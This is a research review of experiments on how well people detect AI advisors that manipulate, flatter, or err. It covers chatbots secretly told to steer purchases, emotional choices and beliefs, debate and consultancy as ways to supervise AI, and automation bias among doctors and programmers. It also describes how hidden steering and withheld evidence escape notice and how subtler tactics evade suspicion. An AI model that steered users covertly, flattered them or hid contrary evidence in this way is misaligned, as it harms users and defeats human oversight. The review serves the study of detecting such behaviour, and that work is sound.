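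More than two-thirds of people who received manipulative advice about purchases from an AI agent mentioned no ulterior motive, and most of them called the agent helpful. They also rated its advice about as sound and informative as participants rated the neutral agent's.

Giving the agent a list of tactics didn't lead more people to harmful options, but it may have made the agent's steering easier to notice. In purchases, 11 people mentioned an ulterior motive when the agent had the list, compared with 5 when it didn't, though this difference could be chance.

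The manipulative agents were about as influential on emotional problems as on purchases, but probably less than half as likely to attract suspicion. In both areas, they raised harmful switching by about 30 points over the neutral agent. Of the people who received manipulative advice, 16 of 76 mentioned an ulterior motive when the advice was about purchases, compared with 7 of 78 when it was about emotional problems. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 25.

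Users have good reasons to be less suspicious of emotional advice. A person shopping for a fitness tracker knows that somebody profits from the sale and can compare the recommendation with their budget, but someone advised to keep their distance from a friend can't easily see who would benefit. The agent with tactics also behaved differently in the two settings. On emotional problems, it hardly ever used false urgency, and 46% of its replies tried to create pleasant feelings, compared with 30% on purchases.

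The experiment may underestimate the danger in emotional advice. The problems were hypothetical. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress, so the sample lacked some of the people most likely to depend on a chatbot for emotional support.

### Steering what people believe

People can compare the options when choosing a book or a fitness tracker, but they may have nothing similar to check when their beliefs are changing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports 1,035 conversations about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and then rated it again. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial,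 even in high-risk investments.

Of the six groups, two talked to an assistant with a hidden harmful aim, two to one with a hidden beneficial aim, and two to a neutral assistant. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high for participants whose assistant had a harmful aim. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, but that figure includes the neutral groups and people's normal inconsistency in placing a slider, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

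The researchers asked participants how manipulative the assistant was and whether it had pushed them toward a harmful or a beneficial decision, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether people can tell a harmful hidden aim from a beneficial one, or either from no hidden aim.

The paper does show that the text of a conversation is a poor guide to its effect. The researchers ran several existing automated tests for manipulation on all 1,035 conversations. Results from the yes-or-no tests for manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.02 and 0.04). Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.14). A user who could spot tactics as well as these tests might still not know how far the conversation had moved them.

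People who are looking for manipulation also disagree about how much they see. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same rating only 35% of the time, although their ratings tended to rise and fall together.

The largest study of this kind, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave their views on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Some then read cards with one-sided information, while others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been secretly given the goal of steering them in a particular direction. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. They suggested no tactics to the other and told it not to deceive anyone.

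On public policy, the version of the model instructed to use eight manipulative tactics used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version without those instructions. Yet the two versions were about equally likely to change people's views, and both did better than the cards. On investments, both versions also did better than the cards at changing people's allocations and getting them to stake part of their bonus. The results for supplements were weaker and less consistent.

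Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in beliefs and behaviour, how often the model used manipulative tactics, and participants' impressions of the model. Their main results report how knowledgeable, helpful and repetitive the model seemed, among other qualities, but not how many people felt manipulated. So the largest experiment on AI manipulation doesn't show how often people detect manipulation or how often they suspect it when there is none.

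It does suggest that watching for well-known tactics would offer limited protection. When the model had only a hidden goal, more than 91% of its replies on public policy contained none of the eight tactics. So some of its influence may have come from ordinary arguments.

Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other people or groups. Participants may have recognised the emotional pressure and resisted it. But the model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would produce the same correlation.

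### Autocomplete and flattery

Software can also influence people without appearing to give advice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, and an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The views of people who used the assistant moved toward that side. Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

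A writer might see that autocomplete suggestions lean one way and still believe they had no effect, especially after rejecting several. Autocomplete also makes the source of an idea hard to trace, because accepted suggestions become part of the writer's own essay.

Flattery is a different problem because people may notice it and like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who discussed their conflicts with other people with an AI assistant. Participants whose assistant took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted this assistant more than one that didn't flatter them, and rated the two as about equally objective.

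An AI assistant can flatter users without having a hidden aim, because developers train models partly on users' ratings and users tend to reward agreement. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but it matters for detection because users lack the usual grounds for suspicion when they hear nothing that conflicts with what they already think.

### What people notice and what they miss

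The table lists the results that include how often people noticed the steering, with the pooled lie-detection result for comparison. For *AI Watchdog*, the hit rate is the share of participants who flagged at least one of the ten manipulative messages.

| Study and setting | What counted as noticing | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues: persuasive chatbot | Reported bias when asked | 22.3% | 10.7% | 0.48 |
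| Salvi and colleagues: concealing chatbot | Reported bias when asked | 14.6% | 10.7% | 0.19 |
| Salvi and colleagues: labelled chatbot | Reported bias when asked | 39.9% | Unknown | – |
| Sabour and colleagues: purchases | Mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted | 13.2% | 0% | 1.17 |
| Sabour and colleagues: purchases, with tactics | Mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted | 28.9% | 0% | 1.71 |
| Sabour and colleagues: emotional problems | Mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted | 8.1% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
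| Sabour and colleagues: emotional problems, with tactics | Mentioned an ulterior motive unprompted | 9.7% | 2.5% | 0.54 |
| *AI Watchdog*: travel and work tasks | Flagged a message | 20% | Unknown | – |
| Bond and DePaulo: lies by strangers | Judged a statement to be a lie | 47% | 39% | 0.20 |

The labelled chatbot has no d′ because no group received the same warning about an honest chatbot.

People detect manipulation by AI advisors well below the 47% rate at which they detect lies, but they also raise far fewer false alarms, so the gap mainly reflects a higher threshold for suspicion. The d′ values, which measure detection ability separately from that threshold, suggest that people are no worse at noticing a manipulative AI than at noticing a lie, and may be somewhat better when the AI pushes hard.

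People seem to notice obvious pressure most. The best evidence is the statistically significant gap between the persuasive and concealing chatbots, with about 400 readers in each group. The results for the agent with a list of tactics fit this pattern but could be due to chance. Emotional advice drew fewer remarks than advice about purchases. Flattery is among the least noticed tactics, since participants in *AI Watchdog* rarely flagged it.

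Levine's list of triggers for suspicion helps explain this pattern. A sales pitch suggests a motive, and a recommendation that exceeds the user's budget contradicts something the user knows. Emotional advice usually does neither. Agreement doesn't either, and people enjoy being told they are right.

If people notice obvious pressure, a manipulative advisor has reason to avoid it, but the experiments disagree about how much influence it would lose by doing so. The chatbot that concealed its steering lost more than half of its influence over readers' choices. But the agent without a list of tactics led people to harmful options just as often as the agent with one, and Gemini changed views on public policy about as often without instructions to manipulate as with them. The readers were choosing among books that were equally good on average, so a chatbot that stopped pushing had few other ways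 to influence them. When users feel unsure of an answer, an advisor may be able to influence them by seeming to know it.

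## Can people judge an expert whose work they cannot check?

Readers choosing a book and investors comparing two funds could have checked much of what the chatbot told them. AI safety researchers study people who can't, because they want to know whether humans could supervise AI systems that know more than humans do. In their basic experiment, called consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers to a question without seeing the material that settles it. A consultant who has seen the material argues for one of the answers, which the researchers pick at random, so it is wrong about half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides.

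In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate, in which a second advisor with the same material argues for the other answer. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But the judges in these experiments know that their advisor may be arguing for a falsehood. The experiments therefore measure how well people detect falsehoods when they are already on guard, and ordinary clients would probably do worse.

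### A single advisor who is wrong half the time

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software confirmed as genuine. When one debater advised the judge alone, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time. When that debater argued for the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time.

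If exactly half of the consultants were wrong, these figures mean that judges rejected 60% of wrong answers and about 12% of right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, far above the 0.20 for people judging strangers' lies. The judges had the advantage of being able to ask questions, demand quotations and see the right answer after every session. They came from the same small group as the debaters, so they also knew how a person argues for a false answer.

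Judges with a human consultant were still badly overconfident. Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges with a human consultant averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of that. They were right three times out of four, but so confident when wrong that they would have scored better by saying 50% every time and stopping immediately.

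The AI consultant, OpenAI's GPT-4, was a much worse liar and fooled judges only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when it was right, rejecting 26% of its correct answers. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a clumsy lie exposes a dishonest consultant, but judges have no equally clear sign that a consultant is honest.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the consultant on similar stories and had software choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right in 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. In tests with an AI judge, choosing from more drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, so the judge became less accurate as the consultants became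 more persuasive.

The stories were fiction, so judges had no opinions about them beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already held either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as the consultant. Their accuracy was 61.4% before the consultancy and 60.0% after it.

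In the paper's breakdown of sessions, that small overall change combines a rise in accuracy from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right with a fall from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If we count rejecting the consultant's answer as a flag, d′ was 0.58 before judges had heard any arguments and 0.67 afterwards, so the consultant hardly changed how well people told true claims from false ones. It did make them much more likely to accept whichever answer it defended, much as the chatbot in Bayreuth did with index funds.

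The consultant was somewhat more persuasive when it was right. It persuaded 75% of judges who had started with the wrong answer, while a wrong consultant persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. Jones and colleagues found a similar advantage for the truth only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer.

Judges did no better with a more recent model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 defend true or false statements about obscure technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges were right 51% of the time before questioning the model and 49% afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

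### Evidence that never appears

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every session in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge had gone along with the consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues also found that failing to extract evidence was the most common cause of error with human consultants, at 52%.

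So most of these judges weren't gullible in the ordinary sense. The consultant showed them genuine quotations that seemed to support the answer and avoided the passage that would have disproved it. A judge who suspects this can ask whether anything in the story contradicts the answer. But if the consultant produces nothing, the judge can't tell from that whether no such passage exists or the consultant is hiding it.

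An invented example shows how little the judge learns. Suppose that an honest consultant, asked for contrary evidence, always says truthfully that there is none, and that a dishonest one manages to hide it 90% of the time. A judge who begins by thinking it equally likely that the consultant is dishonest should, after hearing "there is none", put the probability at:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

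The question has moved the judge by three percentage points. Now suppose that a rival advisor has read the same story and would find and quote the damaging passage 80% of the time. If the rival finds nothing, the probability that the consultant is defending a wrong answer falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

Silence from someone who would gain by speaking is much better evidence than silence from someone who would lose by it.

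Asking the consultant more questions helps only if they test something new. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats each question as a check and asks how often a false claim would pass it and how often the person would carry out the check wrongly. If a false claim had a 50% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it would pass all five about 3% of the time. But a consultant who has decided to hide a passage will hide it every time, so repeating the question doesn't add an independent check.

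In a few of the human consultancies, careful questioning drew out the right passage. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate when consultancies had more rounds. But a judge who hasn't read the story has to guess what to ask about. Unlike the interviewer in the briefcase experiment, these judges knew only what the consultant chose to tell them.

The amount of evidence an advisor offers is also a poor guide to whether to trust the advisor. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, probably because they had no opponent who could make their claims more believable by not objecting. But the consultants' judges were less accurate than the debaters' judges.

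People who can't check an advisor's work may also treat the advisor's knowledge as a reason to defer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which discusses how people supervise AI, predicts that people will be more likely to defer too much when they believe a system knows more than they do. Clients find it hard not to defer to a dishonest expert because honest experts deserve some deference.

### Adding an advisor for the other side

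The table compares judges who heard one advisor with judges who heard two opposing advisors. The last column shows whether judges could see genuine quotations from the source that settled the question.

| Study | Advisors | Accuracy with one advisor | Accuracy with two opposed advisors | Verified quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | 74% | 84% | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | Yes |
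| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% | No, but advisors cited sources |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% | No |

Except in the 2023 test with GPT-4, judges who heard both sides chose the right answer about nine or ten percentage points more often than judges who heard only one. GPT-4 was poor at opposing another debater as well as at lying. It quoted less than half as much evidence as the human debaters and often repeated the same quotations.

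In the COVID-19 experiment, the second advisor helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies ended with the judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 8.6% of debates. Hearing both sides also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The score measures error, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" gives 0.25.

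How much a second opinion helps depends partly on who gives it. In two-thirds of the mistaken debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the advisor with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the question. Human debaters made similar mistakes. Judges also contributed to the wrong verdicts, for example by ending a debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

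It also matters whether the judge can check what the two advisors say. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, there was no source text, so judges had to compare two fluent accounts of a subject they knew little about. After reading the debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, but only from below chance to not far above it. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy after reading it was 61.3%. Carro and colleagues cite earlier research in which debate didn't consistently help unless the advisors had information the judge lacked. When Khan and colleagues took the quotations away, their AI judges became less accurate, because an advisor with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

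Having an opponent argue back doesn't cancel out manipulative rhetoric either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias: returning to information readers had seen early on, arguing from logical fallacies, using needless jargon or padding its case. These techniques shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The individual techniques had effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant alone.

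Two features of the design probably made the techniques look stronger than they would be in a live argument. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not tell readers that an argument was a fallacy or that a technical term meant nothing. Even so, the human judges could read both sides' arguments and earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

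### One honest advisor and two liars

Debate gives the judge one advisor on each side, but in Deception Chess, a series of online games that hobbyists began in 2023, the liars had a majority. A weak player, advised by three stronger ones, played against a computer. One advisor was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. Two games are too few to show how often people see through such advice, but they illustrate how a player can notice deception, identify who is lying or resist the bad advice without doing all three.

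The player won the first game, but at the end he was 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest advisor. The liars had mostly recommended good moves in the first half of the game to gain his trust. At one point a liar argued for what turned out to be the best move, while the honest advisor supported a worse one. Later the honest advisor recommended a sacrifice, but this made the player so suspicious that he chose another move. The win isn't strong evidence that he handled the advice well, because he and the computer were both only moderately weaker than the advisors, and the computer made several simple mistakes.

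The second player was new to chess and lost. The decisive mistake was a capture that a liar suggested and the honest advisor called a horrible blunder. The player said afterwards that he had been sure the advisor who suggested it was lying, but he was short of time and made the capture anyway. He had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, which would have meant that any move two advisors supported had at least one honest supporter.

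The gap in skill seems to have mattered. The beginner couldn't follow an argument that ran more than a move or two ahead, so his advisors talked about general principles, and it is easy to find a general principle in favour of a bad move. The honest advisor had good reasons but couldn't show them to him. But the beginner also kept misreading chess notation and might have lost even with three honest advisors.

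### When several advisors agree

People often seek another opinion without asking anyone to argue the other side. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Each advisor was wrong 30% of the time, but none was deceptive. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again.

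With three advisors instead of one, people made more accurate predictions about income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly more accurate ones about reoffending. Five advisors weren't significantly better than one on any task. When five advisors split three to two, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

Agreement among the advisors put pressure on people to conform. The table covers only cases with panels of three in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

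| Task | Panel | Kept own right answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the majority's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income | One dissenter | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 65% | 37% |

People usually gave up a correct answer when all three advisors opposed it. They were much more likely to keep it when one advisor dissented from the other two, but they were also more likely to keep a wrong answer. On the income task, participants facing a divided panel kept 60% of their right answers and 54% of their wrong ones. Dissent made people more willing to go against the majority but did little to help them tell when the majority was mistaken.

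Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members make independent mistakes. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time are all right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. Three copies of one model would always agree and be right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could run many AI agents to create an artificial majority, which would be far harder to arrange with human advisors. A user who asks three shopping assistants about a product may not know that all three run on the same model or earn money from the same seller.

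Competition between advisors doesn't guarantee honesty either. In the lottery experiments by Kurvers and colleagues, a lying advisor could win clients from an honest one because neither could show the clients which forecast was better founded. But in a debate, an advisor with the right answer can often point to a passage that the judge can read.

A second opinion is therefore most useful when the second advisor has seen the same evidence, has no stake in the first one's recommendation and can point to something the client can check. A patient considering an operation would learn more from a surgeon who examines the same scans and won't perform the surgery than from a colleague of the first surgeon who only hears a summary. Two brokers who earn commission on the same fund may both recommend it whether or not it is good. When two advisors disagree about something the client can't check, the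 client has to choose between them by their manner, the length of their explanations or their use of jargon.

Consulting a second advisor can also change what the first one says. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a leader who can consult an aligned advisor, a better-informed but biased one, or both. When the informed advisor's bias is within a certain range, the leader does better to drop the aligned advisor, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias is larger, the leader should drop the informed advisor instead. To apply this advice, a client would need to know how biased the expert is, which is usually what the client hoped to learn from the second opinion.

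## Are experts harder to mislead?

Judges in the consultancy and debate experiments mostly had to rely on what their advisors showed them, but a doctor or programmer who takes advice from an AI system often knows enough to check it. Other people might be hard to mislead because their job is to detect lies, or because they use AI every day and have seen it make mistakes. Knowledge of the subject seems to help most with AI advice, but experts still miss much more than they think.

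### Professional lie-catchers

Police officers, judges and others whose work involves catching liars are barely better at it than other people. A 2006 meta-analysis by Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer, *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, put their average accuracy at 55.5%, against 54.2% for students and other lay people.

Some researchers think a few people are unusually good at detecting lies, even if the averages don't show it. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman tested more than 12,000 people and reported a few dozen "wizards" who scored very highly on more than one test. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal argued in 2007 that chance could explain these scores, but O'Sullivan disagreed. If 12,000 people with a true accuracy of 54% each judged ten statements, about 240 would get at least nine right, and about 20 of those would get at least eight right on a second set of ten. Retesting the supposed wizards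 on many new statements would show whether their skill is real.

Experience may help so little because the signs of lying vary so much. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, describes an experiment with two speakers in which three of four supposedly reliable cues to lying pointed the wrong way. The speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.7 standard deviations on some cues, while truths and lies differed by at most 0.35. A detective who applies what he learned from one suspect's fidgeting may therefore misjudge the next suspect.

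Professionals do much better when they ask the right questions. Levine cites a field trial by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando in which airport security agents screened passengers, including a few whom the researchers had given false stories. Agents who watched for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of these mock passengers, while agents who questioned people about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds. Levine gives only the hit rates, so the questioners may also have suspected more honest travellers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the d′ of 0.20 typical of lie-detection experiments, agents would have had to suspect about 59% of honest passengers to catch two-thirds of the mock passengers.

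People also judge honesty better when they know the context. In a 2010 series of experiments by Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw, people with useful background about the situation judged honesty correctly 75% of the time, compared with 57% for those without it. The first group could compare what the speaker said with what they knew, as a doctor can with medical advice.

### Doctors with a mistaken assistant

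Medical experiments are a good way to study the effect of subject knowledge because doctors with different amounts of experience can receive the same advice. However, the AI giving the advice had no hidden aim in any of these experiments, so they test whether doctors catch errors, not whether doctors detect an intent to mislead.

The best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

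| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, counts any departure from the AI's rating as a flag. It is a minimum because it misses any radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose a different wrong rating. The most experienced radiologists were better at telling when the AI was wrong, not just more skeptical of it, since all three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often (18% to 20% of the time). They still got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

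These figures probably exaggerate the harm the wrong suggestions did, because the baseline was reading with correct suggestions, which may have helped, rather than unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each of these percentages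 comes from only 30 readings.

Experts may find it easier to reject an AI's false alarm than to notice something it missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment with ten readers and a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without the tool. When the tool marked healthy tissue, they were more likely to judge the case correctly than without it (39% against 21%). A mark gives readers a specific claim to check, but they may pay less attention to unmarked areas. This is a bad sign for catching advisors who mislead by omission, although the experiment tested only accidental omissions.

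Language models can also explain their advice, and a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave a convincing rationale for bad advice.

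Deliberate errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice lowered physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 participants diagnosed six invented cases and could consult the advice on each. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was free of deliberate errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice the overall gap. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

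The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so the gap could partly reflect the good advice that one group missed, not only the harm done by the bad advice. The size of the problem also varies with the specialty and the definition used. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias "in its purest form" only about 7% of the time.

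### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Programmers increasingly check code they didn't write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well they do this by giving 36 people an AI agent that wrote short Python programs for tasks such as merging overlapping class times or adding up customers' charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. Each program had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

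Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the checks in another, and passed them but had a hidden defect in the third. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results.

In one program, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's total. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another defect, which combined two classes when one began just as the other ended.

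Participants rarely failed for lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, which would be no use if the agent had planted the defect. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

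People who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of hidden defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so one more success by a beginner would have raised that group's rate by about eight percentage points. The paper doesn't report how often each group wrongly suspected correct code, but suspicion alone wouldn't have fixed a defect, since participants also had to work out what was wrong.

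Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs had done. One participant said that failing a task they had expected to pass made them suspect a trap. In the second round, participants were about as likely as before to do extra checks, but the checks more often led them to recognise the defect. They may have become more suspicious and also learned from the first round what kinds of mistake to look for, whereas an ordinary user may never find out what they missed.

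Seeing the agent visibly fail may also have made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 50% of hidden defects (12 of 24) in the task right after a visible failure, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when a task with correct code came in between. An advisor caught in a mistake might therefore need only one good recommendation to regain the client's trust.

This evidence is weak, however. The 11 tasks came from six people and differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects that came before a visible failure (38.9%) and after one (40%). A rate of 40% implies 14 successes out of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate doubles to 18%.

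### Confident and wrong

In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that their program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. So experts may learn more by asking how carefully they checked, compared with what they usually do, than by asking whether they are sure.

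Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same overconfidence in a larger group. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The researchers showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short Python functions with assertions written by language models, and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether their judgment was right or wrong.

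Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62. That is about three times the 0.20 for people judging strangers' lies, but low for people who had all the evidence on the screen. One function was meant to list the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but would fail on a correct result if the first list contained a repeated item. Only 10% of those who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

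Explanations in plain English didn't make the programmers more accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, they were less accurate than when the explanation was exact, and more confident than when they had no explanation.

Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy. Kaufman and Murali's experiment was larger, so the differences between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may be partly due to chance. The tasks also differed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code, and skilled programmers may be better at thinking of an example that would break it. When ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they used such an example in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong.

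### Does experience with AI help?

Experience with AI does not seem to teach people when to doubt it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents fixed no more hidden defects than others and were no more thorough. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that people who used language models more were better at judging assertions, and Zhu and Molnar found that frequent AI users were no more suspicious of AI-written messages. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI and still scored lower when the advice was flawed.

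None of this rules out a small benefit, especially as *Looks Fine to Me* had only 36 participants. Regular users presumably learn to recognise some common chatbot mistakes, such as invented references. But this would help them against a manipulative chatbot only if it misled people in the same ways, and one that favours a sponsor's product could get every reference right.

### Where subject knowledge stops helping

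Experts can check the advice itself, so they don't have to rely on their impression of the advisor. A pharmacist who sees a dose ten times too high can reject it without asking who recommended it or why. This works best when the advice contains a definite claim that the expert can compare with what she already knows.

Expertise protects people less well when the advisor supplies evidence that seems to support the wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and the medical texts it cited. The system raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 64.6% of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the texts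 supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

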